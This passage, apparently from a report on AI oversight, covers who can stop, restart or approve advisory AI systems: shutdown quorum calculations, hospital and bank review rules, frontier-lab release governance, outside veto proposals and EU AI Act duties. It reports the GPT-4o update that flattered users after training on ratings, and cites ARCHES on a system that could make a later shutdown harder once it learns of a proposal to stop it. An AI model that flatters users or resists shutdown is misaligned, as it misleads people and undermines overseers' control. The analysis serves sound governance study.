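Under a rule like this, New York would have had to take its chatbot offline in the spring of 2024, when the mayor acknowledged the errors, and then look for the people it had misled. ASIC's guide contains no examples of firms suspending their advice, so it is not evidence that they do so promptly. APRA's 2025 review gives some reason to doubt that they do. It covered larger institutions and other uses of AI, but it found weaknesses in how firms monitored AI after introducing it and how they retired it.

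### How many people should be able to stop it

Adams had the power to keep the chatbot running by himself. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the number of people who must agree to a shutdown as a design choice. They suggest that some systems might require all the overseers to agree, while others might let any one of them act alone. They are writing about future AI powerful enough to threaten human survival, but a hospital committee faces the same choice when it decides who can shut down a sepsis alert.

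Suppose that three people review a system independently. Each spots a real fault with probability p = 0.6 and raises a false alarm, when nothing is wrong, with probability 0.05. The chance that they stop a faulty system depends on how many of them have to agree:

- any one: 1 − (1 − p)³
- two of the three: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- all three: p³

Setting p to 0.05 gives the chance of a false stop. The last two columns of the table assume weekly reviews, with each week's result independent of the previous week's.

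| Who must agree | Real faults caught | False stops | False stops per year | Average reviews until a real fault is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | 14% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 0.007 | 4.6 |

With weekly meetings, a false-stop rate of 14% means that the any-one rule would stop a healthy system about seven times a year. Requiring two people reduces that to about two stops in five years, and a real fault lasts only half a week longer on average. However, these figures assume that weeks are independent, which makes the two-person rule look better than it is, because people who overlook a fault one week are quite likely to overlook it again the next.

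The choice between letting any one person stop the system and requiring two also depends on how often faults occur and how much harm they do. If the system has a fault at one review in 50, letting one person stop it is better only if leaving a fault until the next review does at least 23 times as much harm as a false stop. If it has a fault at one review in ten, the harm needs to be only about four times as great.

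These numbers change if holders share what they have seen, because each may become better at spotting faults. Three ward managers might each blame a rise in alerts on a bad week until they compare notes. If sharing raised p from 0.6 to 0.8, the two-of-three rule would catch 90% of faults. But if all three rely on the same dashboard, or wait to hear what the most senior person thinks, they behave like one reviewer, and every rule catches 60% of faults and gives 5% false stops. It therefore makes sense for holders to pool their observations first and then reach their conclusions separately.

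Fear of speaking up does the most harm when several holders must agree to a halt. If each holder who thinks there is a fault keeps quiet half the time, the share of real faults caught falls from 94% to 66% under the any-one rule and from 65% to 22% under the two-of-three rule. A unanimity rule then catches about 3%. Critch and Krueger describe a committee member who suspects that a system should be shut down but hesitates to propose it, because if the others reject the proposal and the system learns of it, the system may make a later shutdown harder. With today's advisory systems, the holder has more reason to worry about how a manager or supplier will react.

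It is reasonable to worry about being blamed for a false stop, because one person takes that blame, whereas three people share the blame for a missed fault. Someone who does the job properly but raises a false alarm at 5% of weekly reviews will raise two or three a year. If the employer reprimands people for each one, those with the authority to stop the system will soon never use it. The employer therefore has to promise in advance that a stop made in good faith will not count against the person who made it, and keep that promise even after an expensive mistake.

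Critch and Krueger also warn that holders might stop a system so often that it becomes useless, or threaten a shutdown to get their way, so the authority to stop it should be revocable if someone appears to abuse it. An anxious holder could see losing that authority as a reprisal. The false-alarm rate offers one way to distinguish revocation for abuse from reprisal. If honest holders each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any week, fewer than one in 50 would raise seven or more in a year. An organisation could therefore leave holders alone below seven and look into their reasons at seven or more.

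### Separate rights to stop and to restart

Anyone who can restart a system can undo a decision to stop it. For example, if a nurse has the alerts paused and a manager can switch them back on an hour later without giving a reason, the nurse's power to stop them has little effect.

Han and Boyle propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Holders of the first right could impose restrictions that the organisation had authorised in advance and limited to a specified risk. These would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. Restoring the system would require new evidence and independent approval. They reason that a few worrying cases may justify a brief stop, even if those cases provide too little evidence to show what went wrong or whether the system is safe to use again.

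None of the three cases fully meets this standard. ASIC wants the firm to correct the fault, test the new version and obtain internal sign-off, but the firm can approve its own restart. If New York had separated the right to pause the chatbot from the right to restart it, a city lawyer, for example, could have paused it in April 2024, and the mayor's office could not have restored it alone. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Piatek explains how Michigan would decide when to turn its alerts back on. The study's scores run to 25 April, after the pause, which suggests that the model kept scoring patients while the alerts were off. A hospital can collect new evidence by comparing such scores with later diagnoses, without exposing patients or nurses to bad alerts.

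A system that is easy to stop and hard to restart could spend too much time switched off. If any one of the three holders can stop the system and reviews are weekly, a false stop occurs after about seven weeks on average. A sound system is then off for 22% of the time if independent approval to restart takes two weeks, and 2% if it takes a day. Requiring two of the three holders to agree to a stop reduces the time off to 1.4%, even with a two-week wait for approval.

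Whether 22% is acceptable depends on how valuable the advice is. It may have been acceptable for Michigan's sepsis model, which required eight assessments for every case found. TREWS, a competing sepsis tool, appears to be far more valuable. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, losing the alerts would lead to up to one extra death for every 30 patients who would otherwise have received that response. The true number is probably lower, because clinicians would treat some of these patients promptly anyway. Even so, a hospital that paused TREWS for two weeks because of a false alarm could do serious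 harm.

Han and Boyle partly allow for this. They judge a restriction J by two tests:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of the harm the restriction is meant to prevent, and u is the minimum useful service the system must still provide. A total shutdown always passes the first test but fails the second whenever u is above zero. Holders should therefore look first for a narrower limit, such as pausing the alerts on one ward. If no restriction passes both tests, Han and Boyle accept that a continued stop or a complete shutdown may be right. Whoever sets ε and u decides whose risk and whose loss of service count.

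The proposal is a research agenda for groups of AI agents, and nobody has tested it on an advisory system. It also does not say how soon the review must follow a stop. This matters because a holder who expects a two-week outage will hesitate to stop the system on weak evidence, even though the separate right exists to allow that. A deadline would help. If reviewers had to report within a day and found that the alarm was false, their finding could serve as the new evidence and the system could restart at once.

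A real fault requires a longer suspension, because the repaired system is in effect a new version. The organisation could release it first to a few volunteers, as the Mayo Clinic does with new algorithms, while everyone else keeps using the fallback.

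## How release is approved or refused

Someone has to decide whether a hospital's sepsis alert may go into use, both when the hospital first considers the tool and after a fault has been repaired. A team proposes the release and gathers evidence, and people who did not build the system look for faults in it. An authoriser then approves the release, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. If the system goes into use, someone should check later whether it works as well as the tests suggested.

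Mistaken approvals often come to light because staff and patients run into the faults, but mistaken refusals leave almost no evidence. Nobody can count the bleeds that a rejected tool would have flagged, just as nobody could observe how the defendants whom bail judges detained would have behaved if released. Authorisers therefore hear more about the bad systems they approved than about the good ones they refused, which gives them a reason to refuse. The team that wants the system and the manager who paid for it press for approval.

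### Duke's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, requires teams to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care with a programme called ABCDS Oversight (for "algorithm-based clinical decision support"). The rule, described in Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, covers both machine-learning models and formulas that clinicians agreed among themselves. A committee and three specialised subcommittees review the tools. In 2022 they were responsible for 52, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

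According to the review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, one of the programme's four phases is a "silent evaluation", in which a tool runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its advice. Pausing Michigan's sepsis alerts offered the same chance to gather evidence safely.

Duke Health's draft form, *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), lists the evidence that a team can then submit. This evidence includes the tool's results on current patients and a check of its answers against the records of a small, representative group. The team also assesses the possible consequences of false alarms, missed cases and "hallucinations" (false statements that a language model generates). It supplies training materials and screenshots of the interface, which show reviewers how much work it takes to disagree with the tool. The committee may require a research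 protocol approved by an ethics board before anyone uses the tool on patients.

Before launch, the team must also propose in writing what to measure, how often, and what would justify updating or retiring the tool. This makes it harder to relax the criteria later, when staff have grown used to the tool and a manager has praised it in public. At a later review, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), the team reports on the tool's performance, its effect on care and how far staff have adopted it. The team must also document changes to the inputs, interface or recommended threshold that could affect the tool's regulatory status.

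Much of this evidence comes from the team that wants the tool. The first item on the form is a "recommendation and rationale to proceed", with no matching entry for a recommendation to stop, though the team must weigh risks against benefits. The wording resembles the leading prompt that New Zealand's case managers received, and here too the safeguard is a reviewer willing to disagree. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes Duke's checkpoints as "stop points", which suggests that a tool cannot automatically continue past them. The readiness form does not identify who could overrule the committee, and Duke AI Health's 2022 account gives the number of models but not the number of refusals.

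Other designs replace some of the committee's discretion with fixed limits. *AEGIS*, a proposed system, sorts each new version of a medical AI into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection by comparing its measurements with set thresholds. In a test on a sepsis model, one version received only conditional approval because the data had drifted between sites, and another went to clinical review because it performed worse than a fixed reference. These limits have the same strengths and weaknesses as fixed triggers for suspension.

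### When the reviewer says no and the sponsor says yes

An organisation can give a reviewer the power to advise or the power to refuse. The difference shows only when the reviewer objects and the sponsor still wants to launch. If the launch goes ahead, the reviewer had only the power to advise. At the Mayo Clinic, for instance, an independent board assesses the risks of medical software that the clinic develops itself, and recommends ways to reduce them. These recommendations may strongly influence what the clinic does, but a recommendation alone does not block a release.

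Many refusals are provisional, because someone more senior can reverse them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 proposed systems have a serious fault. The reviewer refuses 12 of the faulty systems and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so 8 faulty systems go into use. If a manager reverses half of the refusals in each group without looking at the evidence, four more sound systems go into use, but the number of faulty ones in use rises to 14. A manager who examines each case might release six of the refused sound systems and only one of the faulty ones, which would leave 9 faulty systems in use.

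Letting someone overrule a refusal can therefore make sense, but only if that person must examine the evidence and give reasons. It also matters whether that person is under pressure to launch.

### What US bank validators may refuse

American banks have had independent review of their models for longer than most hospitals have. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Such challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Validation should generally be done by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result.

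The full text, which the US deposit insurer also published (copy in FDIC (2024)), set out when a bank was to restrict or refuse a model. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid use of the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until someone had fixed them. If the faults were too severe to fix within the model's framework, "the model should be rejected." Validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and risk-control staff needed authority to restrict a model's use. Control staff could grant only temporary exceptions to the usual validation, with limits such as a deadline for completing it.

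The guidance also suggested that banks could test whether validators had real influence by looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision. By that standard, Allegheny would have had reason to examine its tool, because staff rejected 39% of the automatic recommendations.

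The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced this text in April 2026. The new guidance applies mainly to banking groups with more than $30 billion in assets. Reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but the new guidance omits much of the detail about stopping a model.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
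| Serious faults | Forbid or tightly limit use; reject the model if the faults are too severe to fix | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Use before validation is finished | Possible if data are lacking, or by temporary exception, with other controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
| Power to restrict use | Control staff should have it | Limits are one possible control; no particular staff are named |
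| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |

The regulators say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the new guidance, but they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. A validator who objects to a launch in 2026 can therefore appeal to good practice but can no longer cite an instruction in the guidance to reject the model. Banks may keep their old rules, and some will have good reason to do so.

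The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and software that only applies fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it. It covers a credit score, for example, but not a chatbot that advises the bank's staff. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools themselves. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI in banks.

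Neither version was written mainly to protect the people a model scores. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and wrongly turning down a creditworthy applicant may cost a bank very little. Fair-lending law covers some of these cases, but a validator who looks only at losses could still approve a model that an applicant would have good reason to refuse.

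### Waivers for high-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies must meet minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, though one official can waive them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set these requirements in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees those decisions. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules merely by calling its software advisory, but it can still argue that the output was only one factor among many.

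Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, after which they had to stop using systems that did not comply.

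The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, reassess them and report them to OMB. Limited pilots can also go ahead without the full set of practices if the officer certifies them.

An agency formally may not use a system it has failed to test, and a reviewer's refusal has some force. But the official who can waive the requirement also has the job of promoting AI within the agency. Under the 2011 bank guidance, by contrast, risk-control staff granted temporary exceptions. OMB learns of the agency's waivers but does not have to approve each one first. An agency could reduce the conflict of interest by having a second official with no responsibility for adopting AI countersign every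 waiver.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A laboratory that releases a model decides for everyone who builds on it, not just for one organisation as a hospital or agency does when it chooses whether to use a system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for handling the gravest risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), though the laboratories revise these policies often.

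| Laboratory | Who recommends | Who decides | What the board can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints | Can reverse a decision to launch |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision before the company goes ahead; no specific veto over a release |
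| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | No role named for the board of Alphabet, its parent company |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a launch, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. The board could then reverse that decision, and a committee of directors has the right to demand reports. The board would probably have difficulty with what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, since directors depend largely on management for what they know about a model. If directors hear about testers' doubts a month after a launch, the right to reverse it is of little use.

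Anthropic's safety official has a share in the release decision, not just a right to be heard, but the official and the chief executive work for the same company and face the same competitors. Anthropic also shares the decision with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors. Google DeepMind's councils approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability, so the people proposing a release need a group's agreement. A group is harder to pressure than one person, but outsiders have more trouble learning who was responsible for its decision.

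In all three companies, insiders decide on releases. The companies' policies also focus on extreme dangers, but many harmful faults in an advisory system are more ordinary.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the change made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that some of them relied on it for personal advice.

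OpenAI explained the launch decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured more agreeable answers.

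Before launch, OpenAI reviewed the new version in several ways. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to it in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

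The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it in the release process. Its researchers were separately studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

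OpenAI then had to choose between the test results and the testers' judgment. "In the end, we decided to launch the model," it wrote, because of the positive signals from users, and it called this "the wrong call." It did not say who made the decision. The testers could only advise. Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give its automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the testers' views.

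The good user reactions were weaker evidence than they looked, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the same kind of rating had helped train the model. If training on ratings teaches a model to please people, a test based on ratings will make that look like an improvement, and the testers were the only part of the review likely to notice the problem.

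Some invented numbers illustrate how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60 of those and about 180 of the 900 sound ones. Suppose also that user measures look good for 90% of updates, faulty or not. OpenAI would then see good measures and uneasy testers for 54 faulty updates and 162 sound ones. A quarter of these updates would be faulty, and the good measures would not have reduced the risk. If the measures looked good for only 30% of faulty updates, there would be 18 faulty updates alongside the 162 sound ones, and the risk would fall to 10%.

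In the first case, it is better to hold the update back if a faulty launch does more than three times as much harm as delaying a sound one. In the second, it must do more than nine times as much. Before letting good numbers outweigh a tester's doubts, an authoriser should therefore ask whether the numbers would have looked worse if the tester were right.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days. The rollback was quick partly because OpenAI still had a working earlier version, which an organisation launching its first system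 would not have.

The company then changed its approval process, promising to approve the model's behaviour explicitly for each launch and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking one. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and explain known limitations even in small updates.

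These changes widen the grounds for refusing a release and make it harder to dismiss a doubt just because nobody can measure it. But a tester who feels that something is off still has to convince someone to refuse the release, and OpenAI did not say who that would be or who could overrule that person. If one named person outside the product team had to sign off on the model's behaviour, testers would at least know whom to convince.

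### Two tools that failed their trials

Amsterdam and Nebraska Medicine each stopped a tool after piloting it, when they had evidence from actual use but did not yet depend on the tool.

Amsterdam built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer review for errors or fraud. To avoid the discrimination that had discredited earlier Dutch welfare algorithms, the city chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and consulted outside experts. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project but could only advise.

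According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw (2025), the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens in early tests. The developers reweighted the training data to even out the error rates, and this appeared to work. But in the 2023 pilot, on new applications, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

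Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project. He had supported it, so he had something to lose by admitting it had failed. Mayor Adams was in a similar position when he kept New York's chatbot online. But Smart Check was still a pilot, and the city had said in advance that it hoped for fewer unnecessary investigations and fairer treatment. When the results showed neither, the alderman had little basis for defending it. He could also rely on the caseworkers, who had been doing the same job all along.

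The pilot was worth running even though the earlier tests had looked good. Reweighting had made the model fairer on past cases, but the city needed new cases to test whether the improvement would last. If Amsterdam had approved the tool on the earlier results, it would have found the problem only after the tool had begun to affect thousands of applicants. However, council members doubted that the city should use an algorithm to look for suspicious welfare applicants at all, a more basic objection that a pilot measuring error rates could not settle.

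Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital group, tried out an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment. It shelved the tool because its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, according to *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026).

Whether 80% is good enough depends on how people use the output. Medica's head-scan software can miss bleeds and still be useful, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Researchers and health authorities, however, use registry entries directly. If one entry in five may be wrong and nobody knows which, staff have to check them all. If each patient's record has ten such entries and errors fall independently, only about 11% of records would be entirely correct (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The tool could still have saved work if checking an entry took much less time than creating it, but staff would have to catch errors in text that usually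 looks right, and automation bias makes this difficult.

In both cases the people who refused worked inside the organisation, had measurements from their own cases and could return to the old way of working. None of these conditions is guaranteed at an AI laboratory. It would have to return to a slightly older model, and its competitors may be about to launch.

### "Who can say no?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from that competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most powerful models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but argue that it stops short of control, because the evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop its release.

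One definition of control requires that identifiable people are actually able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. Someone must also be accountable for failing to use that ability. An evaluator who works in the company's offices can detect a problem and challenge the decision to release a model. If the company releases it anyway, the evaluator can only tell the public, and by then the model may already be in use.

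Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three features missing from his plan. The bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows what comes next. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

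Their own design would place an independent team inside each laboratory. The laboratories would pay for it jointly through a fund that an independent body administers, so that none of them pays its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board and then the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
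- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive, so the chief executive could not dismiss them. A contract could create the arrangement, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think only a law would make it last, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work elsewhere.

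For now, the proposal is only that each laboratory publish who can refuse a release, who can override the refusal, how long each new generation of models took to build, and how long an independent review took. A right to refuse comes too late to matter if the review begins only after the model has been superseded. The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors have an interest in its adoption because they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

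### The case against an outside veto

An outside veto would delay good releases as well as bad ones. Suppose that one release in ten has a serious fault, and an outside review takes a week and catches 60% of the faults. For every fault it catches, sound releases wait a combined 15 weeks. That may be too much delay for a chatbot update that the company can undo in a day. The delay is well worth accepting if the release cannot be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and anyone can copy them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a low threshold for a stop would disrupt safe work and a high one would let dangerous work continue.

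Delay also most disadvantages the first laboratory to accept a veto, which could lose its lead to rivals that have not accepted one without making the world any safer. The paper therefore proposes that the veto take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, as some treaties do. This protects the first to sign, but it also lets a few companies block the veto by refusing to sign.

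The reviewers may also come to share the company's view, because they depend on it for access and often for the expertise to understand what they see, and many will have worked for a laboratory or hope to. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Even a supervisor with real power may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outside veto that nobody uses can do harm by reassuring the public. Joint funding, fixed terms and a waiting period before reviewers may join a laboratory would reduce their dependence, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some would remain.

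Accountability is the hardest of the three problems, because a veto divides responsibility for a release. If an outside body approves a model that later causes harm, the company can point to the approval, and the reviewer takes the blame, like the operators in Elish's account of the crumple zone. If the body refuses, people who would have benefited have nobody to vote out or sue. Reviewers may also be blamed for harmful releases but get no credit for useful ones, in which case they will tend to refuse too much, like an immigration officer who fears blame for releasing a detainee.

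Rosenbacke and colleagues would address this with procedural rules. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the laboratory could appeal quickly. The supervisor would have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop. They admit that someone would still have to supervise the supervisor: "There is no last checker, only the next one." An elected government could be the next checker, but it would need people who understand the models as well as the laboratories do.

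These objections are stronger against a general veto than against one limited to irreversible releases. For other releases, refusal by someone inside the company whom the product team cannot overrule would be faster. Outsiders could check afterwards whether that person had ever refused a release. For such a check, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an organisation should be able to give a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can verify, and a stop that it has used or tested. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives the dates and describes a rollback that worked, but does not name whoever decided to launch.

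## How control is divided among suppliers, users, regulators and courts

When OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, every ChatGPT user returned to the older model, including those who had liked the new one. An organisation that builds its own advisory system can decide for itself whether to roll back a version, but one that buys a system shares the designer's role with the supplier. What each can do depends largely on whose computers run the software. The table shows how control is usually divided, though a contract can change this.

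| Action | Supplier hosts the software | Customer runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Supplier, possibly without notice | Supplier writes a new version; customer decides whether to install it |
| Switch it off for one customer | Supplier or customer | Customer |
| Switch it off for every customer | Supplier | Nobody directly; the supplier has to ask each customer |
| Return to an earlier version | Supplier | Customer, if it kept a copy |

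In both arrangements the customer decides which staff use the software, for which cases, and what they do when it is off. A hospital can therefore immediately tell its nurses to ignore a sepsis score, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

Suppliers and customers also each have information the other lacks. The supplier knows how it trained the model and hears complaints from many customers. A customer such as a hospital knows what its staff did with the advice and what happened to the patients. Suppose 40 hospitals each run 200 cases a day through the same software, and a fault spoils one case in 2,000. Each hospital would have about three bad cases a month, too few for most people to see a pattern. The 40 hospitals together would have about 120, so the supplier would receive about 12 reports even if staff reported only one case in ten. A fault like this is easiest to find if customers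 have to report to the supplier, and other customers benefit only if the supplier has to warn them.

### The chain of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes both of these duties legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. It calls the organisation that develops or supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

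Article 14 concerns what the provider must make possible. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in the means of oversight where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must allow the overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
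- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Officials can't use a stop button if their managers forbid it, so Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them (text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The deployer remains free to organise its own staff. But a deployer that let managers forbid every override, as some Polish job centres did, would have trouble showing that its overseers had authority.

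The duty to suspend falls on the deployer as an organisation. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator "without undue delay". The risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights and go beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose, so an occasional wrong answer would not be enough.

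The regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, is the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The table shows who can act on a high-risk system and whom they must tell.

| Who | What they can or must do | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer on the deployer's staff | Disregard or reverse an output; interrupt the system | The deployer sets the procedure |
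| Deployer | Suspend its own use | Provider or distributor, and the authority |
| Distributor | Correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that someone else does | Provider or importer, and the authority, if there is a risk |
| Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Distributors, importers and deployers; also the authority, if there is a risk |
| Market surveillance authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall; ban or restrict the system if nobody complies | European Commission and other member states, if the problem crosses borders |

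Under the Act, "withdrawal" only stops further supply of the system, so customers who already have it can keep using it. A recall also takes the system out of service for those customers, by having it returned or disabled.

Suppose an update to a welfare agency's software starts marking people with two part-time jobs as ineligible for a benefit. An official who notices can reverse the recommendation for one claimant. The agency can suspend the tool, which protects all its own claimants but not those at other agencies. The provider then has to look for the cause, repair or disable the software, and warn the other agencies that use it. If the provider does too little, the authority can set a deadline of at most 15 working days. A tool that wrongly marked 20 people a week would wrongly mark 60 more in that time, so claimants depend on the agency to suspend it first.

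Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* says that a deployer must report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must normally report the incident to the authority within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

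Article 26 leaves some gaps in this chain. It sets no conditions for restarting a suspended system, so the deployer that stopped it can decide on its own to switch it back on, unless the authority has intervened. Deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require deployers to contact those people again if the advice turns out to have been wrong. Australia's financial regulator expects firms to contact people in that situation.

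Some advisory systems also fall outside the rules. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules written entirely by people, which would probably exclude a points table like Poland's. A provider can also seek an exemption by arguing that its system only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify, but the exemption still gives providers a reason to play down what their products do.

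None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), less than a week before they were due to begin. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the duties will reach European hospitals later than welfare agencies.

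According to the compliance company Modulos, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A provider could therefore avoid work by leaving an old design alone, even if a redesign would make the system easier to oversee.

### The FDA's test for advice that a doctor can check

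In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a piece of advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recounts. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

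1. it does not analyse medical images or signals;
2. it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines;
3. it supports a healthcare professional or makes recommendations to one;
4. it enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

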